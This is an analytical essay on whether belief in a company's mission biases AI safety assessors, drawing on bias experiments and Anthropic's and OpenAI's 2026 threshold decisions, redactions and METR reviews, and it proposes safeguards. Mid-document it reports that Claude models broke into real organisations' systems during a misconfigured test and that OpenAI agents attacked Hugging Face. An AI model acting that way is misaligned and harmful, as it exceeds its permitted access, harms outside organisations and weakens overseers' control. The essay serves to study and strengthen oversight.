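In public health, the cause a researcher favors is often a general one, such as reducing obesity, rather than their own invention. Cope and Allison's *White Hat Bias* (2009) gave that name to distortion "in the service of what may be perceived to be righteous ends". It examined how later papers described two studies of sugary drinks and body weight. Each study had both statistically significant and non-significant results (cited in Lusk, *Do Scientists Mislead?*), so later writers could choose which to mention. FoodNavigator-USA's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009) reports that 84.3% of the papers citing one study and 66.7% of those citing the other described the results in a misleadingly positive way.

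These figures measure how often people misdescribed the evidence, not why. Cope and Allison only conjectured that the cause was righteous zeal and indignation at the food industry, and some researchers may have been careless or copied earlier papers that were. The American Beverage Association's *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles* shows that the drinks industry was quick to publicise the finding. That does not make the finding wrong, but anyone criticised by righteous people can benefit from accusing them of bias, and AI companies could make the same accusation against campaigners for a pause.

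Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* collects later cases. Of 437 articles that cited a major trial of the antiviral remdesivir for COVID-19, 55.8% mentioned only benefits and 6.4% only harms. According to the entry, ordinary optimism and journals' priorities during the pandemic may have contributed. Another case is a study that claimed vaping raises the risk of heart attacks, although many of the heart attacks happened before the people started vaping. The journal later retracted it. This error is more serious than selective citation because the data showed the order of events.

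Some researchers worry that treating conviction and money as the same kind of problem might make financial conflicts seem normal and distract from a major cause of bias that institutions can prevent (*Are All Conflicts Alike?*, Cambridge University Press). The same could happen at an AI company if its leaders worried so much about the mission's subtle influence that they neglected the conflicts of interest created by their assessors' shares.

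### Accountability, money and warnings

Whether accountability helps depends on whom the expert answers to. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors who felt answerable to the client were more likely to give a favourable report than those who felt answerable to people in their own firm. People's judgments tend to drift towards the known preferences of whoever they answer to. Accountability could therefore add to the bias of a safety assessor who reports to an executive with well-known views on staying at the frontier.

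The risk of a personal loss can have the opposite effect. *The Effects of Exposure to Practice Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgements* found that tax professionals recommended an aggressive position less strongly for a risky client than for a safe one, even though the two clients' transactions were identical. The advisers were more cautious where a mistake could cost them money, but this also meant that they did not judge the evidence on its merits for every client.

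Suspecting bias may make reviewers more careful. In *The effect of source credibility on tax professional judgment in consulting engagements*, tax professionals reviewing colleagues' memoranda were most thorough on a kind of project that people in the field consider prone to bias. The results did not support the view that strong incentives necessarily impair objectivity. However, the reviewers were checking other people's work, and it is harder to be suspicious of one's own.

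Paying people to be accurate did not remove the bias in the valuation experiments. The agents also could not tell when they were accurate. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. The rewards were a few dollars, and much larger ones might have had more effect, but it is hard to correct an error without knowing that it exists or how large it is. The earlier *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual version of this process "moral seduction", in which professionals often do not realise how compromised they have become.

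Warnings about bias have had mixed results. The Big Four auditors leaned towards their supposed client despite a consent form that mentioned bias. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic experts name willpower and introspection as remedies and see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. In psychotherapy research, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* cites evidence that being aware of allegiance and accepting that it may matter can reduce its effects. The German experiment also tested a structured way of comparing hypotheses, which made no significant difference. The bias seems able to survive mild warnings and small rewards, but the studies provide much less evidence about stronger warnings or larger rewards.

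### Applying the results to AI safety assessors

None of these experiments tested the staff of an AI company. Some differences between the participants and safety assessors suggest that taking a side would bias assessors more, and others suggest it would bias them less. The most important difference is that many assessors fear the technology they are assessing.

The forensic experiment gives some reason to think that fear could act as a counterweight. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence, so taking a side can raise an expert's estimate of danger as well as lower it. An assessor who mainly fears her own company's model might likewise rate it as more dangerous than one who mainly fears the rival would.

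She may well fear both. Psychotherapy offers a partial comparison. People who develop a treatment for depression presumably take depression very seriously, but that does not seem to make them harsh judges of their own treatment. If anything, fear of the illness is a reason to want the treatment to work. Someone who regards a careful company as the best protection against an AI catastrophe could feel the same about the company's models. But a therapy rarely causes the illness it treats, whereas the model might itself cause the catastrophe. The experiments cannot show how the two fears together would affect her judgment.

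Real employment is also a much stronger influence than a 15-minute talk or an imaginary client. Employees choose their company, work there for years and make friends there. The experimenters assigned people to sides to exclude that choice. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* examines whether experts' views differ before anyone hires them, and the views of people who join a company with a mission very probably do. On the other hand, assessors spend weeks on the evidence and discuss it with colleagues, whereas most of the experts in these studies worked alone and briefly. Some assessors also know that outsiders such as METR will read the result.

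With those reservations, the experiments can be used for a rough check on the employee's calculation. Under the higher cost of delay, she would have released the model only if she cut the weight of the evidence from 4 to below 2.5, a discount of more than 37%. In the second experiment, the sellers' agents' private valuations were 26% above the professors' figure, and the buyers' agents' were 30% below it. A 30% discount would have left her weight at 2.8, and she would still have held the model back. The comparison is loose because a valuation doesn't measure evidence, but it suggests that halving the weight was somewhat pessimistic, while the discount of a fifth in the example of five successive models was not.

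If the gap found among the auditors carried over unchanged, a company's attachment to its own side would turn a refusal into an approval in about 8 of every 100 borderline cases. A company that decided five independent borderline cases in a year would then have about a one-in-three chance of approving at least one that a less attached assessor would have refused, and nobody would be able to tell which one it was.

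AI companies could replace these guesses with a direct test modelled on the forensic experiment. Assessors would receive the same file of mixed results on an unnamed model. Half would read that the model belonged to their own company and that a careless rival was about to release something similar. The other half would read that it belonged to the rival. About 22 people per group would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the biggest one among the forensic experts. Detecting one as small as the auditors' would take about 115 per group, probably more assessors than one company has, so several companies would have to run the test together.

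## What actual decisions to proceed or hold back show

Until a company runs such a test, the best evidence comes from what companies decided when real models came close to a threshold. If a company's assessors lean towards release, we would expect them to clear borderline models too often, and some of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 look like that. In other cases, Anthropic and OpenAI made decisions that took more time or money than a more convenient judgment would have.

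### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research. If it could, the RSP then in force required the company to write a detailed case identifying the most pressing ways the model might pursue its own aims and explaining how the company had reduced the danger. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

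The finding rested mainly on the survey that METR criticised, in which 15 of 16 staff members said that the model could not do the job and one did not answer. If one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model could do it, a random group of 15 would include none of them about 21% of the time, so the survey could easily have missed a minority of that size. The 16 also worked for the company whose model they were judging.

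METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and it had more information than the public did. According to its updated review, METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

The February finding fits the bias hypothesis, because insiders made a subjective judgment in their employer's favour. But it had fewer practical consequences than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in the same announcement. That report covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the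 public text to match the newer one. A company trying to avoid this work would be unlikely to do so much of it voluntarily. The finding mainly spared Anthropic from having to announce that its model could replace a junior researcher.

### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic changed the research threshold before and after that decision. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up model improvement. Two weeks after it placed Opus 4.6 below the entry-level threshold, it replaced the whole policy with one that has no separate threshold for entry-level work.

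Anthropic dropped the line just as its models approached it, which looks suspicious, but it kept the duty attached to the line. It now assesses the danger from misaligned models, meaning those that might pursue harmful aims of their own, in its regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than sixty pages on the subject, including a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

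The remaining threshold is about speed. Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means the company makes two normal years' progress in one. This is a demanding standard because yearly gains multiply. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models become nine times better by this measure. At double the rate, they would become 81 times better in a year (9 × 9).

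The April 2026 revision ruled out a reading under which doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. Doubling productivity may not double the pace of research, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Like the July revision described earlier, the April one was defensible but removed a way of crossing the threshold. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its staff looked as hard for wording that was too lenient as for wording that was too strict.

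The current wording also makes the threshold easier to cross in one respect, because Anthropic must count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The company used that provision four months after the July revision.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that its leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of 2, which would put it just below the threshold. METR reviewed this section with access to a private version of the report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

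Anthropic's statement was therefore true by a margin of 0.03. In November METR published its own estimate, based on benchmark scores, of how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025. It estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is more than forty times as wide as the margin. Measurements this uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so competent assessors could have reached either conclusion.

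In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR criticized the public version more sharply, saying that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

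The finding was defensible, but the public account of the evidence was more reassuring than the private one. In the German forensic experiment, taking a side similarly changed which evidence people stressed but not their overall rating. But the company may have removed figures to protect its secrets and unintentionally made the text milder.

METR had reviewed another part of the same report two weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, and did neither. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

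METR's agreement that the risk was low is good evidence that bias had not led Anthropic to a dangerously wrong conclusion by the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence that the process was unbiased, because a poor argument can lead to a true conclusion. If the company uses the same argument for a more dangerous model, the conclusion may be false.

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold soon afterwards. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it revised the warnings to investors twice in about two weeks. Between the two revisions, it published Claude Mythos 5.2's system card, which describes the model's tests.

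| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

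Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz was more critical in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, and he thought this ruled out confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. METR's figure came from a newer internal model, but he considered the two models reasonably close in ability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also concluded that the company had probably already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own view, and she had not seen the unredacted report.

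Mowshowitz calls such marginal assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological weapons. No expert team that used the model had produced a report scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he complained that nobody could tell what score would have been high enough. Without a known cutoff, each slightly better model can pass for the same reason as the one before.

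The November determination counts against the idea that Anthropic would keep rewording the threshold to avoid crossing it. The determination also had much milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy, because the company no longer has to pause. Its plans at this threshold include more ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour. The determination is consistent with the argument for the February rewrite, that staff would answer more honestly if less depended on the answer. One determination cannot confirm that argument, especially since METR had published its own, less reassuring assessment five days before.

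### The letter to Congress

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four cases. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

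In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin says Anthropic later walked the claim back, but he does not quote the correction or say when the company made it. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, so the letter was probably a mistake, but it is unclear exactly which part Anthropic withdrew.

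The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real computers, but not whether they should have noticed that the computers were real, or what their behaviour implies about how they would act elsewhere. In its September assessment, Anthropic treated the models' alignment as something to investigate, which was a better response to the evidence than ruling out misaligned goals. This assessment may or may not have been the correction Calvin meant.

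The company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one case. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so the people who assessed that model in February did not know about it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The omission seems to reflect an inadequate search more than biased judgment, but it shows that preparing evidence for outsiders can expose errors before the outsiders read it.

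The letter is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic assesses risk, because people who write to legislators for a company usually argue its case and may not be the people who test its models. The letter does show that Anthropic could choose the more favourable reading of an open question and present it to lawmakers with too much confidence.

### Decisions to hold back

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are filters and security controls against chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule out that it did. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. OpenAI took a similar precaution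 in July 2025, when it launched its ChatGPT agent with the biological safeguards required for a High-level model, although it lacked definitive proof that the agent had reached that level.

In these cases, the companies treated doubt as a reason for caution. An assessor who was discounting worrying evidence would have been more likely to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. But both companies released their products. When safeguards are ready, a company can switch them on and go ahead without resolving whether they are needed, so someone who wanted a prompt release could support the cautious finding too. A company's decision when the safeguards are not ready is a harder test of bias.

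Anthropic had also made the precaution easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but Obsolete found that it had dropped this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though Obsolete noted that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to give early warning that a model was approaching them.

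Delaying the Mythos models was a more expensive choice. Anthropic withheld general access to models of this class until June 2026. As Mowshowitz explains, it now sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has stricter safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos, which has more permissive ones. A company devoted to staying ahead should be most reluctant to hold back a finished model while competitors sell theirs. However, it can still use a withheld model in its own research, so the delay may reduce its revenue more than its lead.

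OpenAI has given up more than a few months of sales. It paused training of its latest models in August 2026 and again in September, and Reuters reported late that month that the company had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Commercial interest and a wish to stay ahead would both have favoured releasing the model, so the decision to shelve it is one of the clearest examples of a company acting against those motives.

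The pauses show that evidence of danger can overcome whatever bias exists, but they are weaker evidence of how the same people judge borderline cases, such as a small, inconclusive trial. By the time of the pauses, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and regulators and the public were watching. An attack on another company is much harder to explain away than a mixed test result, and in the forensic research, experts seemed most likely to favour their own side when the evidence was ambiguous.

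David Robinson was close to those judgments. He led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including Astra's, and resigned in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that their culture is the problem, more than particular rules. Of the people who have spoken publicly, he is among those whose work was closest to that of the employee in the story, since he turned test results into a document for others to rely on. But a careless culture can come from commercial pressure or haste as easily as from belief in a mission, and OpenAI's pauses suggest that caution sometimes prevailed there.

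The choices that Amodei lists as having cost Anthropic money mostly concern politics and business, such as a dispute with the Department of War and the company's call for a stronger SB 53 than the version that passed. They have little bearing on whether Anthropic's assessors read test results fairly.

The strict biological filters are more relevant. Amodei said the company adopted them because it had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biological weapons, and had blocked possible attempts at misuse. The filters sometimes refuse legitimate requests from scientists who would pay for the answers. A company that habitually discounted worrying evidence could easily have done so here, because the trial results were uncertain and the filters were very costly. This is probably the best evidence on his list against a general bias, although it comes from Amodei himself.

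### Commercial interest points the same way

Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Someone who holds the mission rationale would also worry about falling behind, but for a different reason. So a company's decision to approve a borderline model cannot by itself show whether commercial or mission motives influenced it, if either did.

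Most of the decisions that fit the mission-bias hypothesis fit a commercial explanation equally well. A company preparing for one of the largest share offerings in history had financial reasons to find that a model was below a threshold, reassure Congress about hacking incidents, and publish a mild account of its progress.

Commercial and safety motives can appear in the same sentence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).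 He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

Both reasons may be sound. Other developers probably would use the information, and if faster progress is dangerous, publishing it could do harm. But McCandlish's job requires him to approve Risk Reports, and his concern about the race and his company's commercial interest favoured the same decision. If he had been wrong about one reason, the other would still have supported the decision.

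Financial interest sometimes favours the more alarming finding. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so its lawyers have reason to disclose bad news in a prospectus. This may be why Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors may also have welcomed the news, because a company whose AI doubles the speed of its research could pull ahead of its competitors. Anthropic could therefore have made the determination out of candour, legal caution or a wish to impress investors, and the filing does not show which.

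### What outsiders do not see

A company that clears a model usually publishes a system card and starts selling the model, but it may publish nothing about a model it holds back. Suppose a company clears ten of 20 borderline models and holds back the rest. If it announces all the releases but only two of the holds, outsiders will see ten approvals in 12 decisions, or 83%, and may suspect a bias that does not exist.

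Anthropic's August report mentions an unreleased internal model called Model 2. Mowshowitz could only guess why the company had not released it. The model might be too specialised for customers or too dangerous, or Anthropic might have feared that releasing it would help others go faster. Holding it back would be evidence against bias if danger was the reason, but would not be evidence about the company's caution if the model was merely too specialised.

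Publicity can also distort the record in a company's favour. A company earns credit with the public and possible recruits when its chief executive announces a large pause, but nobody hears when a team decides not to repeat a small test. The known holds are therefore probably more dramatic than the typical one, and bias would most easily affect the typical borderline decision.

Published reports also mostly contain the arguments that prevailed. If someone at Anthropic argued in July that 1.97 was close enough to 2 to count, the August report probably wouldn't include their colleagues' answers. Those answers would help show whether colleagues were disputing the measurement, for example by saying the baseline was wrong, or letting the race affect the finding, for example by saying a competitor was catching up.

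Anthropic based its November determination partly on what it expected from future models. Its redactions also prevented METR from sharing its forecasts of how those models would perform, so readers can't check that part of the reasoning.

Even a complete list of decisions would be too short to reveal a small bias. Suppose everyone knew that an unattached assessor approves 21% of borderline cases and an attached one 29%, the rates for the two groups of auditors in the experiment described earlier. Each approval would then multiply the odds that the assessor is attached by about 1.4 (29/21), and each refusal would multiply them by about 0.9 (71/79). If the assessor really was attached, it would take about 170 decisions, on average, to raise those odds by a factor of 20. The public record contains perhaps a dozen, and nobody knows how often an unattached assessor would approve borderline AI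 models.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

A more efficient method would be to have outsiders judge the same cases as the company, using all the evidence, and record their findings before learning the company's. Where the findings differed, an unbiased company would be the more lenient side about half the time. If the company were more lenient in at least nine of ten disagreements, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin lands heads at least nine times in ten flips only about 1% of the time.

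This became more practical in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff members received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. They could also see the cases in which the company decided to hold back, if it kept records of them.

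Such a comparison would reveal a lean but not its cause. To separate the influence of the mission from that of money, researchers would have to look for decisions where one is much more at stake than the other. A model that Anthropic keeps for its own research brings in no sales but can greatly affect which company leads. A small, cheap model for customers can earn a lot of money while hardly affecting the lead. It would also help to compare periods when the nearest rival was one the assessors distrusted with periods when it was one they respected.

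| | A delay could let a distrusted rival lead | A delay would not affect who leads |
|---|---|---|
| **A delay would cost a lot of revenue** | Both motives favour release | Only the commercial motive favours release |
| **A delay would cost little revenue** | Only the mission favours release | Neither motive favours release |

If the company was more lenient than the outsiders only in the left-hand column, whatever the revenue at stake, the mission would be the better explanation. If it was more lenient only in the top row, money would be the better explanation. Leniency in all four cells would suggest something else, such as pride in the company's own work or confidence from knowing the models well.

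As a second check, a company could privately ask the assessors how much worse they expect things to go if a rival leads, and compare the findings of assessors who hold many shares with the findings of those who hold few. The groups would be small, and people who believe strongly in the mission may also have joined early and own the most shares.

The outside reviewers may be biased too. People who work for METR tend to worry about advanced AI, and some of them might call a model dangerous where a neutral specialist would not. Overly cautious reviewers would produce the same lopsided count of disagreements as an overly lenient company. A second group of reviewers with no position on the AI race, such as specialists in biology or statistics who work in other industries, would help show which side had misjudged the evidence.

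## Safeguards against mission-driven bias

Comparing a company's findings with outsiders' could take years to show a bias, and companies are clearing models now. Accountants do not have to wait for proof of bias. If a threat is above an acceptable level, they must remove the circumstances that create it, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work.

### Removing the cause or stepping aside

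A company cannot order its staff to stop believing that a careless rival in the lead would be dangerous, and an assessor who had to renounce that belief to keep her job would probably hide it. But the company can change some of the circumstances that bring the belief into safety assessments. It can keep assessors from briefing legislators or giving recruitment talks on why the company must stay ahead. Its leaders can also say in advance how far behind they are willing to fall. If the employee in the story knew that the leaders had accepted a four-month gap, two more months of testing would seem much less threatening. Nobody has tested whether announcing such a limit changes assessors' judgment, and rivals could exploit the announcement.

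Stepping aside is more practical for people who argue for the strategy in public, because others can check what they have said. A company could bar people from signing the finding on how dangerous a model is if they have recently campaigned for the company to stay at the frontier or for it to stop. At Anthropic this rule would apply to Amodei, whose defence of the company's place at the frontier Mowshowitz reprinted in full. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the RSO decide both whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. Amodei could give up the first decision and keep the second, where his views on rivals are relevant.

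Recusal is a harder question for Sam McCandlish, the RSO. He has argued that publishing certain details would help other developers go faster, but that is different from arguing that Anthropic must lead. He also said in a public statement, reprinted by ETV Bharat, that he leads much of the company's safety work, so the assessment would lose a lot of knowledge if he recused himself.

The experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents gives some support to recusal, since people who had argued for a client gave slanted valuations even when they earned a fixed fee. But a deputy who reports to the recused executive may approve whatever the executive would have approved. The rule also does not cover believers who have never given a speech about the mission, and it might lead ambitious staff to keep their opinions private.

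### Separating the finding from the decision

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by a US National Research Council committee, considered a similar problem at agencies that regulate dangerous chemicals. Critics suspected that the rules an agency wanted were shaping its estimates of how harmful a substance was. The report recommended a clear distinction between risk assessment, which concerns what the evidence implies about harm, and risk management, which also considers costs, politics and alternatives. It advised against moving the assessors to a separate organisation, because assessors and regulators had to talk to each other to interpret the estimates properly.

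In an AI company, the assessors would write an estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous with its current safeguards, sign and date it, and give it to someone outside the product and research teams. The executives would wait until then to consider the downsides of delay, including anything they feared from a rival. They could decide to proceed despite the estimate, but could not edit it.

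This stops an executive's view of the race from changing the finding after the assessors have finished. It doesn't help if the assessor has discounted the evidence herself. In the earlier example, the employee would have signed and filed 3.8% as sincerely as 7.4%. The evidence for the separation also comes mostly from long use by regulators, with few controlled tests.

The committee knew that assessments contain choices that the data cannot settle, such as whether tumours in rats predict tumours in people. It wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices that would apply to every substance, so that nobody could choose the assumption that suited a particular case. People assessing an AI model face the same kind of choice when they decide whether good answers to written questions predict success in a laboratory.

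### Fixing the standard and limiting what assessors know

The employee could settle that question before she sees any results. She would write that high scores on the written questions, combined with an inconclusive practical trial, are four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. She would also fix the number of testing rounds, so that the team could not stop at the first reassuring one. Once the results came in, the probability of danger would be 7.4%, which is above the release limit even if the company counts the harm of a rival's lead. If she learned something new, she could still lower the ratio from 4 to 2, but she would have to file a dated amendment with her reasons.

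Medicine provides evidence that commitments of this kind matter. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had to begin registering their main outcome in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, but researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results have more ways to find a success.

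Standards for AI models go out of date faster than standards for heart drugs, which is partly why Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. A believer in the company's mission could also write a lenient standard from the start, but she would not yet know which results it would need to allow, and outsiders could object before any decision depended on it.

A company can also control what assessors know while they work. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years earlier. They told the examiners that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore that information. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one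 stood by the original match. The sample was tiny, but the examiners were experienced, and four of the five departed from their own earlier judgments.

Some forensic laboratories have a case manager who knows all the facts of a case and passes on only what the examiner needs. A case manager at an AI company could similarly withhold the release date and news about rivals from employees who judge a model's safety. This couldn't work perfectly, because employees read the newspapers and can see colleagues preparing for a launch. But the people who grade a practical trial could easily score each volunteer's work without knowing whether the volunteer had used the model, which company made it or when it was due out.

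Some news about rivals, such as the safety record of a similar model, is useful evidence. The case manager can release it after the assessor has recorded a first risk estimate, and the assessor then records a second. If her estimate falls from 7% to 4% after she learns about a competitor's safety record, a reviewer can judge whether the record justifies the change. A competitor's launch date alone would not justify a lower estimate, because it isn't evidence about the safety of the model being assessed.

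### Asking again without the rival

The executives could answer the release question twice, once as things are and once as if no competitor existed, and publish both answers. With the employee's discounted estimate of 3.8%, the company would release the model only if it counted the rival. If the two answers differed, the decision depended on the rival. Anthropic could also use this comparison as a simple test of whether marginal risk played a "major role", in which case its board and trust must approve.

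According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the risk would still be very low if every developer had models and practices like its own. This assessment is independent of any comparison with careless rivals, but it does not show what Anthropic would have decided if it had no such rivals.

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a similar exercise by giving research on the death penalty to people with strong views about it. Asking them whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction made their ratings much more even-handed, while asking them to be fair and unbiased had little effect. An assessor could ask the same question about the small practical trial.

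The two published answers would not reveal an error they share. If the employee halved the weight of the evidence, both would start from 3.8% and be wrong in the same direction. Executives could also claim they would have released the model anyway, and nobody could prove otherwise. But they would have to make that claim in writing, next to an estimate of the danger and an account of the benefits that doesn't mention the race.

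### Dissenters and forecasts

Companies often ask someone to play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports experiments in which people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced someone playing the role. This difference is plausible, because colleagues know that a devil's advocate will stop arguing when the meeting ends. Other experiments suggest that an appointed critic is still better than none.

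A real dissenter would write a minority opinion, which would go to the board unedited with the main finding. This could expose a shared assumption that five agreeing assessors would never mention. Anthropic has some of the necessary protections. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to someone other than the RSO, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and it says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. But these channels are mainly for reporting broken rules, and someone who thinks her colleagues gave a test result too little weight may have no breach to report.

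The main difficulty is finding dissenters at a company where most people joined for the mission. The assessment team may have to borrow one from a university or from a department with no role in the strategy. It should look for people who doubt the claims about the race, since it will probably have plenty who worry about the model.

Assessors can also record numerical forecasts of events whose outcomes will become known, such as whether outside testers will get around the filters within three months. If an assessor gives ten such events a 10% chance each, about one should happen. If her forecasts are right and the events are independent, four or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so that result would be a strong sign that she underestimates danger. Detecting bias this way takes far fewer cases than comparing approvals and refusals.

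A wrong forecast does not show whether mission-driven bias caused the error. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was about 1.9 times. Neither METR's team nor Greenblatt had a stake in Anthropic's lead, so an Anthropic assessor could make the same mistake without being biased by the mission. Forecasts of catastrophe are also almost impossible to score, because once one comes true it is too late to use the record.

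### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

All these procedures depend on the company following them honestly, so the next safeguard is to let outsiders judge the result. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each decide that the public version omits such information, so no single person can prevent the second condition from being met.

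The first condition is easier to avoid because Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the research threshold was about the company's overall progress, not a particular model. That could leave room to argue that a given report covers no highly capable model. But Anthropic has also planned for a "disinterested" outside party to review how it carries out the safeguards that go with the threshold.

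Since April 2026 the LTBT has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz said the LTBT had not requested one for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic let METR review two sections of that report anyway.

The board and the LTBT normally get the report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and reviewers get it within a week of them. Anthropic then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Their review can therefore correct the public record and influence the next decision, but it usually comes too late to change the one under review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may later require this.

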